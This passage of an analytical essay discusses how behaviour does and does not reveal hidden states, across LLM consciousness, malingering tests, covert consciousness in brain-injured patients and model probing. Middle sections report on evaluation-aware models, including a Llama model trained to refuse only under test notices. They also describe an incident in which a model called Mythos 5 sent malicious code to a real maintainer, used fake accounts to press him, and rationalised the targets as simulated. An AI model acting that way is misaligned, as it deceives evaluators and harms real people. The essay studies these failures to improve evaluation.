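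They defend the modest position that people can attribute beliefs and desires to a language model in a thin sense, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the usual causal role of a belief. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They grant that a model's training on people's reports of experience plausibly fully explains why it produces such reports, and that this explanation does compete with the explanation that it is conscious.

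On LaMDA's fear of death, they are close to Andrews and Birch. The real disagreement is over whether to attribute beliefs and knowledge by default. If a model names Sacramento as the capital of California, Schwitzgebel and Pober want a further argument before anyone infers that it knows this, whereas Grzankowski and colleagues would accept that it does until someone finds a good reason not to. They rely partly on how readily people describe chatbots in mental terms, which is weak support because people also confided in Weizenbaum's two hundred lines of code. Their reply about training is much stronger, and it means that researchers have to test what a model learned instead of inferring it from how the model learned.

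### Signs that training could not have supplied

The philosopher Susan Schneider suggested keeping an AI system from learning what people have said about consciousness, then asking it about ideas that conscious beings grasp easily, such as leaving one's body or surviving death. If the system still described an inner life, copying would be a poor explanation.

People write about their feelings everywhere, including in novels, recipe reviews and customer complaints, so removing every philosophical essay from a model's training data would leave most of this writing in place. Removing all of it might leave the model with no words for an experience, and we could then learn very little from its silence. Outsiders would also struggle to check the removal, because companies seldom publish their training data.

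Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, called her proposals promising but flawed. One flaw, described in Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, is that many people who doubt machine consciousness think no outward behaviour could prove it, so they would not accept a pass. This is a serious problem for a test meant to settle a public argument, but a pass could still be useful evidence to someone more open-minded.

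A second remedy is to look for signs that no text describes. Changing the details of a familiar problem can expose a copied answer. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models have given this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. The error shows that the model was relying on the familiar version, but not that it cannot reason, since people make similar mistakes, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

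This works because the altered riddle has a right answer that differs from the copied one. With feelings, nobody knows the right answer. A researcher could invent a situation no one has described, but a model that has learned how people generally behave in pain could still predict a plausible reaction to it. Grzankowski and colleagues note that it is unclear how different a new test has to be before earlier examples stop helping. To show that a new sign indicates feeling, researchers would also have to study it in people or animals, and later models could learn from the published results.

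Andrews and Birch prefer a third remedy, looking for "deep" markers in how a system is organised, such as the kinds of computation it performs. Training on human text rewards a model for its output, so there is no obvious reason for the model to end up organised like a human brain. If researchers knew which features of that organisation were essential to sentience, finding them in a machine would be much better evidence than anything the machine wrote.

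Researchers don't yet know which features are essential to consciousness. The leading theories rest mainly on evidence from humans, who may share many features that have nothing to do with being conscious. Andrews and Birch compare this with the search for life on other planets, where biologists have only life on Earth to study and can't tell whether all life needs DNA. Studying monkeys and rats doesn't help enough, because their sentience probably has the same origin as ours. Andrews and Birch therefore recommend studying much more distant animals. If sentience evolved separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in insects and crustaceans, then a feature that all three groups share might be essential to it. If it evolved only once, in a worm-like ancestor more than 500 million years ago, the groups would not be independent cases. That finding would still be useful, because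 it would count against theories that require something like a human cortex.

Three groups is a small sample, and they share much besides sentience, including nerve cells and bodies to look after. To tell which shared features matter, researchers would also need animals they could confidently say feel nothing. According to Andrews and Birch, nobody has systematically looked for sentience in starfish or jellyfish, so researchers can't confidently use even these animals for the comparison.

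## What can tests show when the subject may be pretending?

Mimicry needs no intent, and a jellyfish is not trying to mislead anyone, but a person may be. For example, a man who wants compensation for an accident might pretend that it left him deaf, choosing each answer to suit what he thinks the examiner is looking for. Putnam's super-spartans do the reverse and hide pain that they feel. In both cases, the examiner needs a test whose result the subject can't easily control.

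### Scores worse than guessing

In a forced-choice test, the examiner plays a tone in one of two short intervals, and the man has to say which, guessing if he must. If he hears nothing, he has an even chance of being right each time. Over 50 rounds he will get about 25 right, and about 97% of the time he will score between 18 and 32. The probability that he scores 15 or fewer is

[C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.0033

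or about 0.3%, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 50 rounds right.

A man who can hear may score this low because he avoids the right answer, and he has to know the right answer to avoid it so often. If he gives it only 30% of the time, he has a 57% chance of scoring 15 or fewer, compared with 0.33% for someone who is guessing. The likelihood ratio is 0.57/0.0033, or about 170. Even if only one claimant in a hundred pretended in this way, such a score would raise the probability of pretence to about 63%. Someone who had mixed up the two answer buttons would also score very low, so the examiner should check for that before accusing anyone.

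The test works only on clumsy pretenders, because a less extreme strategy soon hides them among the people who are really guessing:

| How often the pretender gives the right answer | Average score | Chance of scoring 15 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 57% |
| 40% | 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 25 | 0.3% |

An ordinary score is therefore almost no evidence that the subject is honest. A deaf man scores above 15 in 99.7% of tests, and the pretender in the middle row does so in about 90%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1.

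Clinicians catch more pretenders with tests that look harder than they are. In the Test of Memory Malingering, a patient sees 50 drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Most people with real memory problems do very well, so examiners become suspicious of scores below 45, a cut-off far above chance. But this cut-off depends on studies of how genuine patients perform, whereas the 0.3% is simple arithmetic, and a patient with dementia may score below 45 without pretending.

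### Judging by manner

Watching how people behave while they talk is a much poorer method. The standard figures still come from a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which covered 24,483 judges. Without special equipment or training, the judges distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

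People judged 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies, so a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If half of all statements are lies, that verdict raises the probability that a particular statement is a lie from 50% to 55%. Police officers and other professionals did no better than anyone else. An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues suggests why: of the 158 possible cues they examined, most had little or no connection with lying. Liars avoided eye contact hardly more than truthful people did. In most of these studies the liars had little to lose, so the results are weaker evidence about people with a great deal to lose.

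### Models that behave differently under test

A language model may also behave well only when something suggests that it is under test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, worked out what an evaluator could then learn from its behaviour. The evaluator wants to know whether the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as intended. The argument uses four definitions:

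- A history, h, is a sequence of inputs and the model's responses. A test, E, covers a finite set of histories.
- An alignment hypothesis, θ, specifies how the model would behave in every possible history.
- The policy π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that a model described by θ takes action a after history h, when it also has some further information z.
- A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information that correlates with being tested. The model doesn't have to think about tests or want to deceive anyone.

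The last definition covers two cases that look the same during the test. In what Santos-Grueiro calls fragility, the model has merely picked up a habit tied to the format of test questions. In strategic dependence, it behaves well under test in order to pursue some other aim later.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only finitely many histories and that some of the possible hypotheses describe models whose behaviour can depend on z. It also assumes that at least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that match on every history in the test but differ on some history outside it. It follows that no test of this kind can show which of the two is true. If the model complies, the evaluator learns only that its policy is one of those that would comply under the test.

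This follows because the probability of any test record is a product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over z. If the responses have the same probabilities under θ and θ′, the whole record does too, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

### How much follows from testing being finite?

The third assumption is nearly equivalent to the theorem's conclusion, because a test can't separate two policies that match throughout it. The proof never uses the assumption that behaviour can depend on z, and a model that ignored every sign of being tested could satisfy the other two assumptions. Moore's experimenter faced the same limit in 1956, as did anyone who tried 369 random codes on a six-digit lock.

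Evaluation awareness undermines the usual remedy for finite testing, which is to draw test cases at random from real use. Angluin's guarantee for random tests holds only if the model behaves in the tests as it would in use. If it can tell the two apart, even 300,000 clean results may show only how it behaves when tested.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a program that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in real use they are there only half the time. One version of the program always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. In 100,000 simulated test runs, each failed less than 0.01% of the time. In simulated use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A handful of tests without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed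 the second program, but more tests with them would not have helped.

A model can't respond to a difference it has no way of detecting. Santos-Grueiro uses this to limit how far its behaviour in tests and in use can diverge:

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

Here R is whether the model is in a test or in real use, with each equally probable, and Z is everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R), calculated with natural logarithms, measures how much information Z gives about R. V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action. Suppose the model's only evidence is one cue, which points to either a test or real use and is right 55% of the time in both cases. Then I(Z; R) is about 0.005, and V can be at most 0.10. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit on V rises to 0.86, which still allows the model to behave very differently in tests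 and in real use.

The formula gives evaluators a good reason to make tests realistic, whatever they suspect about the model's aims. But even with a limit of 0.10, a model that never attacked anyone in tests could attack someone in a tenth of real uses. The limit also depends on what the model can detect, and evaluators may miss some of the cues it picks up.

### A switch trained into a small model

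Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on roughly 1,500 examples to show that such a policy can exist in a real model. The model had to answer each request with the label "refuse" if the request appeared below a notice that the model was being evaluated, and "comply" if it appeared below a notice that the model was in ordinary use. The model chose the right label every time on requests it had not seen before.

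Santos-Grueiro then reworded the notices without changing their meaning, which produced these results:

| | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,440 reworded evaluation notices | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| 1,440 reworded notices of ordinary use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Of the 2,880 answers, 459 (15.9%) were right. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from the original 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 0.84, meant to measure how much compliance under evaluation depends on the wording of the notice. But the 15.9% combines both kinds of notice. For the evaluation notices alone, the model was right 32% of the time, so the gap is 0.68. All of that gap comes from answers with no valid label.

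The model also output "refuse" about equally often after both kinds of notice. It had evidently learned to respond to particular wording rather than to whether it was being evaluated. An evaluator could have discovered the switch by changing or removing the notice.

Santos-Grueiro presents the experiment only as proof that such a model can exist, and it does prove that. It also shows that a switch of this kind is not too complicated for ordinary training methods to produce. It provides no evidence of how often models acquire one by accident, because the training examples rewarded exactly this behaviour.

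### What passing is still worth

That a test can't identify a model's policy doesn't mean that the result is worthless. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 80% likely to behave well everywhere, 15% likely to misbehave openly and 5% likely to behave well only under test. A model that misbehaves openly has a 10% chance of passing, and the other two kinds are certain to pass. After a pass, the probabilities become:

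| | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves well everywhere | 80% | 92% |
| Misbehaves openly | 15% | 2% |
| Behaves well only under test | 5% | 6% |

Passing a test is good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave openly, but it cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only pretends to during tests. Santos-Grueiro calls testing indispensable for finding faults and objects only to treating a pass as proof of how a model will behave everywhere. A failed test is usually more informative because it at least shows that the model can behave badly.

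### The attack on a real maintainer

Evaluators recently had to work out what one such failure meant. *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes how the institute's security team discovered the failure on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems during a routine test of hacking ability. One of the models under test was Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

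In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have believed this, and if so, the attack would reveal a mistake about who was real more than indifference to harm.

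Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

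If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was a fictional character, the added information about who would suffer should have stopped it. After about four additions on average, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it was evidently able to act on what the summary contained.

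Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence in just three models that answers and actions conflicted.

These models answered correctly when questioned about the harm, so we shouldn't conclude that they were lying. They may not have considered the harm while working. In the runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its behaviour on long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this. In either case, an evaluator who had only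 asked questions would have judged the models too favourably.

### Was the reasoning biased?

Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments for the claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is almost no evidence either way.

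Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability does not explain this well. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

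This is suggestive, but some of the one-sidedness may come from the choice of case. Because the maintainer was a real person, models that concluded this could give good reasons, while those that concluded otherwise had mainly bad ones to offer. It would help to repeat the experiment with a maintainer who was part of the exercise, since an unbiased but careless model should then give some bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real.

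### The same score for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a freak result. In each, a model had a hacking task with a specified target and a history of failed attempts, and could attack an outsider instead. They measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and which reasons its written reasoning mainly gave when it did not:

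| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
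| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but they would probably behave differently if the attack became easier. GPT-5.5 might go ahead once the obstacles were gone. The stated reasons are only suggestive, because many runs gave several and a model may be wrong about its own reasons.

Opus 5.5's perfect score is also hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that the task was a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models were also better at identifying the purpose of the test when the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. A written suspicion doesn't by itself establish evaluation awareness, because the model might have behaved the same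 way without the suspicion. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would need to vary the signs of a test while keeping the opportunity to attack the same.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may instead do things it would not do to real people, which would bias the result the other way. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do in reality, so the researchers left the model out of the replay of the incident.

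They still recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says nothing is real. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people, and a model's belief that nobody can get hurt offers little reassurance if the model reaches it too easily.

### Unable or unwilling?

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing what a model is able to do. If a model can't carry out a harmful task, it won't do so in real use, whatever its goals are and whether or not it is being watched. Evaluators who can show this inability don't need to infer the model's goals from its choices, and their conclusion also covers situations that behavioural tests left out. Good behaviour in a test supports a prediction about real use only if the model would behave the same way there.

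Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its assessment of their alignment made severe hidden misalignment unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed these arguments for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence.

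Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an outside opinion of Anthropic's evidence, without independent tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that misaligned reasoning might have escaped detection, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities.

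It is easier to establish that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, at least on a fresh problem without help, but it might conceal one it has by failing on purpose, as a person can feign hearing loss in a hearing test. If a model scored far below chance on multiple-choice questions, we could infer that it knew the answers, but we couldn't tell whether a model scoring at chance knew them. Khanbayov and colleagues note that developers and regulators can both have an incentive to accept a test that understates what a system can do. They also cite Barnett and Thiergart's argument that behavioural tests can never put an upper limit on a capability, because failing to find a capability is not evidence that it is absent.

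A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with that ability would probably have succeeded. That depends on how good the test is and whether the model was trying. Mythos 5's unsuccessful attacks are fairly good evidence of what it couldn't do in those conditions, because it kept looking for a way through. Poor results on a test that a model had some reason to fail would be much weaker evidence.

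A model can also be too capable for the available tests. Before Mythos 5's release, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. It solved some tasks that no public model previously evaluated by METR had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks alone could no longer support this judgement, so METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

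Even when tests correctly show that a model can't do something, the result applies only to that model with the tools it had, and may not apply to the next version. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This time METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

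## How often is a state present when behaviour does not show it?

A subject can have a state, make no attempt to hide it, and still fail a test for it, because most tests also require other abilities. To squeeze a doctor's hand on request, a patient has to hear the request, understand it, keep it in mind and move the hand. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* points out that a problem at any step between hearing and movement can prevent the response. A doctor who takes a missing squeeze as a sign of unconsciousness is assuming that nothing else prevented it.

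### Imagining tennis

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues described a woman who was in a vegetative state after a traffic accident. Patients in this state open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles, but nothing they do shows awareness of themselves or their surroundings. The researchers put her in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow to active parts of the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her house (McDonough, 2026, *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*).

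In healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, and imagining the house activates regions involved in navigation, such as the parahippocampal gyrus. The woman's brain activity was indistinguishable from theirs. Owen's team concluded that this "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware."

Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that although people who imagine playing tennis show this activity, people who show it aren't necessarily imagining tennis. Words associated with an action can activate the same areas involuntarily, sometimes without awareness. The original researchers had compared "imagine playing tennis" with "relax", but could have compared it with "do not imagine playing tennis". Greenberg (2007), in a comment of the same title, suspected that the last word of each instruction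 had triggered the activity, and suggested testing a sentence with no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis."

In a control of this kind, healthy volunteers heard the same key words without being told to imagine the tasks, and McDonough reports that the results counted against an automatic reflex. This is a good answer to Greenberg, though an injured brain might react to words differently from a healthy one.

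Nachev and Husain also objected that nobody had tested whether the woman could choose. If her scans had shown nothing, the researchers would have concluded that she was unaware, not that she had chosen not to cooperate. A later study gives better evidence that some patients can choose. *Consensus on covert awareness* reports that 5 of the study's 54 patients managed the imagery tasks, including two whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. One patient used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about their own life. An automatic reaction to a word can hardly explain this, because the patient has to work out the answer and then pick the image that stands for it. But McDonough notes that such communication has succeeded only rarely.

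### One in four

In covert consciousness, also called cognitive motor dissociation, a patient does not respond to commands at the bedside, but brain recordings show a response. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it in 353 adults at six centres. Examiners first assessed each patient with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard bedside test that covers hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. Patients were also given instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

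| At the bedside | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The first group included 101 patients who showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the other 140, who were in a coma or a vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded on fMRI or EEG.

More surprisingly, 69 of the 112 patients in the second row failed the brain test, even though they had followed commands or spoken intelligibly in front of an examiner. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the test is harder than the bedside examination because a patient has to concentrate on the task for several minutes. They had also set strict rules for counting a response, and the alertness of patients with brain injuries varies over time. Even among healthy volunteers, the share who had passed such tests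 ranged from 70 to 100% across studies.

### What the 38% implies

The 112 patients who visibly followed commands give a rough measure of how often the brain test misses that ability. Suppose that the test detects it equally often in both groups and never gives a false alarm. Then the share of unresponsive patients who passed is the true share multiplied by the detection rate, so

true share = (60/241) / (43/112) ≈ 0.65

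or about 66% with the rounded percentages. On these assumptions, about 156 of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands, and the test missed 96 of them. More than half of those who failed the test would have had the ability.

This calculation illustrates the reasoning and is not an estimate of how common covert consciousness is. Both assumptions are doubtful, and Bodien and colleagues conclude only that their 25% may be too low.

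The detection rate may differ between the groups. Some unresponsive patients may think clearly but be unable to move, and the test would detect them more often than it detects patients who can barely follow a command. If the test detected 70% of the unresponsive patients who have the ability, the true share with the ability would be 36%. If their injuries made the task harder and the test detected only 25% of them, nearly all the unresponsive patients would have the ability.

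The answer also changes with the method:

| Method | Detected among patients who visibly followed commands | Detected among unresponsive patients | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 10 of 32 (31%) | 11 of 61 (18%) | 58% |
| EEG only | 8 of 37 (22%) | 13 of 101 (13%) | 60% |
| Both | 25 of 43 (58%) | 36 of 79 (46%) | 78% |

Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the groups are small. Patients who had both tests may also have differed from the rest. The six centres recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks, and the share of unresponsive patients they identified ranged from 2% to 45%.

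### Positive results without a command

The other assumption is that the test gives no false alarms. If it sometimes does, the formula becomes

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If 5% of patients who lack the ability test positive, the implied share of patients who have it falls from 65% to 60%. If 20% do, the share falls to 27%.

In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) measured how often EEG analyses give a positive result when nobody has asked the patient to do anything, a check of the kind *Covert Consciousness* (2025) had proposed. They took ordinary clinical recordings, marked when commands would have come, and ran ten published analyses. Seven gave positive results for 0 to 7% of patients, and the other three for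 14%, 22% and 23%. Those three also gave positive results for 12 to 27% of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

One of the three, which Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011, is among the methods Bodien and colleagues cite. It treated several measurements from a single command as independent, which made chance differences look significant. A corrected version reduced the false alarm rate in a new group of patients from 22.9% to 0.8%. It still detected a response in 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting.

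Repeating a test adds to the problem. In another of the three analyses, 14% of patients had a positive result after one run, but 63% had at least one after seven runs.

These figures don't show that the patients in the original studies were false positives. Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the analyses from published descriptions, and a second attempt at two of them gave quite different results. They also used recordings from patients who had heard no commands, whereas the false-alarm rate in the formula is for patients who hear a command and don't follow it. The study is still a strong reason not to assume that the rate is zero.

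Differences between studies in how often they find covert consciousness are hard to interpret. Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, in *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, combined 94 studies of 2,652 patients and found signs of covert consciousness in 32.8%. Studies found fewer cases when they used stricter rules and more when they ran more EEG sessions per patient. Stricter rules may miss real cases or exclude false ones, and extra sessions may catch a patient at a better moment or produce more false positives by chance.

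### What changes in a patient's care

Doctors and families often have to decide about life support within days of an injury. McDonough cites research suggesting that 70% of deaths from traumatic brain injury in intensive care follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment because they wrongly think a patient is beyond recovery, the patient's death will seem to confirm their prediction. Egawa, Ader and Claassen (2024), in *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, describe a study of unconscious stroke patients in Japan, where withdrawal is less common. Doctors had judged within four days that these patients had no chance of a meaningful recovery. Almost half died within six months, but three were able to live at home and one returned to earlier levels of activity.

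A positive brain test can be a reason for more hope, but families need to know that it does not guarantee recovery. In a 2019 study at Columbia University, 41% of intensive care patients with signs of covert consciousness could look after themselves within a year, compared with 10% of those without. Other studies have found no such link. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, reports that about 60% of patients with covert consciousness do not regain even partial independence.

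A positive result also gives doctors a reason to look for ways to communicate with the patient. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) reports that unresponsive patients in intensive care could control a computer tone using a standard EEG.

A negative result should change our estimate of whether a patient is conscious much less than a positive one. Hawkins describes a patient who failed an fMRI test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. McDonough describes a man who vividly remembered conversations from a time when nobody realised he was aware, and who is still distressed by his memories of it. Hawkins recommends that staff treat unresponsive patients as conscious whatever the scans show, because denying a conscious person's needs is a worse mistake than talking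 to someone who can't hear.

It is less clear what these patients experience. *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research* discusses the objection that Owen's team had tested the woman's will, not whether she felt anything. It replies that willing something is itself a kind of experience, and that she had to understand the instructions before she could follow them. It also allows that her brain may have done all this without any experience. That seems unlikely, since people who concentrate on an imagined scene for minutes are normally aware of it. Also, no one had trained her brain to produce convincing scans, the way developers train a chatbot to produce convincing text. But her scans gave no evidence of whether she was in pain, bored or frightened.

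### Two errors about language models

Language models can't be paralysed, but other obstacles can stop them from showing an ability. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of missing such an obstacle and concluding that the model lacks the ability. Researchers might have made this mistake with the models that followed English grammar but judged sentences badly.

The claim that an obstacle hid a model's ability is only a hypothesis until someone removes the obstacle, as Lampinen did by giving models worked examples of nested clauses. If a model still fails after researchers simplify the question, supply examples and change the format, the claim becomes much less plausible.

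The second error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to conclude that a model's competence isn't genuine because its internal method is unlike a human's. Researchers can make this error even when the model succeeds. A clerk who multiplies large numbers by adding their logarithms can multiply, even though most people learn another way.

Some methods are inadequate, such as the pure retrieval in Block's conversation machine. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar method should therefore ask which problems it can solve and where it would fail. Millière and Rathkopf recommend alternating between behavioural experiments and studies of the model's mechanism, using each to correct the other.

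### Better beliefs than answers

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that a model's activations can contain more accurate information than its answers. They had three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play three games with hidden information. In the first, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In the second, a form of poker, it couldn't see the other players' cards. In the third, The Chameleon, all the players but one knew a secret word, and those who knew it had to work out who didn't.

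The researchers asked the models about the hidden facts and trained probes to predict the same facts from the models' activations just before the models acted. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts, including the opponent's strategy and the opponent's card. The models' answers were more accurate for the fifth, the secret word. The possible words had no natural order, so for this fact the researchers used a cruder method that measured how closely the activations matched the model's representation of each word.

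Sobotka and colleagues say that the probes recover the models' "internal beliefs". That is somewhat generous, because the probes learned from many games with the right answers supplied, while the models had to answer without such training. Estimating a fixed strategy mainly requires counting how often the opponent has chosen each action. If the activations merely record the past choices, a probe could learn to compute those counts itself.

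The researchers therefore checked whether the models used the information. They shifted the activations towards a different belief and measured how often the model's choices moved towards those it made when that belief was true. In the game with two actions, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, it happened about half the time, no more often than chance. The information had some influence on what the models did, but often not much.

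One reason was that the model preferred whichever action came first in the prompt. It often gave the first action a probability above 90% when that was the best reply to the opponent's strategy as decoded by the probe, but usually gave the second action a much lower probability when that was the best reply. An observer who saw only its choices might have concluded that the model had misjudged its opponent. Stating the strategy in the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently raise the models' scores.

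In one task, a model had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced by matching past choices to one of two strategies. Probes for the larger models identified the type correctly more than 75% of the time. When the strategies also varied with the type of round, the probes' accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' poor performance on this harder version is more likely to reflect missing knowledge, since the probes found little of that knowledge either.

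### Information before the right answer

Information can also become readable inside a model before the model answers correctly. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained small recurrent models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before answering. The models learned to follow chains of relations in an invented world. A question with two links might ask for the neighbour of Anna's boss, and harder questions had more links. Each question had 40 possible answers.

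Lam-Muir trained probes to predict the right answer from the activations, using only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly. One model received its questions in English-like sentences and another in abstract symbols:

| Accuracy on unseen questions | Sentences | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Guessing from how common each answer is | 4.8% | 4.6% |
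| Guessing at random | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The result for symbols is fairly convincing, since the probe was right more than twice as often as either a probe on an untrained model or a guess based on the most common answers. The result for sentences is much weaker, because the probe was barely more accurate than the guess. In both cases, the model's activations contained at most weak information about the answer, which the model may not have used at all. The model therefore did not have an answer ready that it failed to give.

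Lam-Muir also recorded performance during training. The model that read sentences took 13,055 epochs, or rounds of training, to master questions with three links. In that time it never got more than 3 of 40 test questions with four links right, and at the end it got none. It then mastered four links in 8 epochs. The ability may have been developing unseen, but the model may also simply have learned quickly once it had mastered three links and began to practise four.

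Tracking the hidden information throughout training would help answer this, but Lam-Muir could not do so fairly because a question left the group under study as soon as the model answered it correctly. The remaining questions were increasingly ones that were hard for the model, so a change in the probe's accuracy could have come from a change in the model or in the mix of questions.

### When a failed test counts

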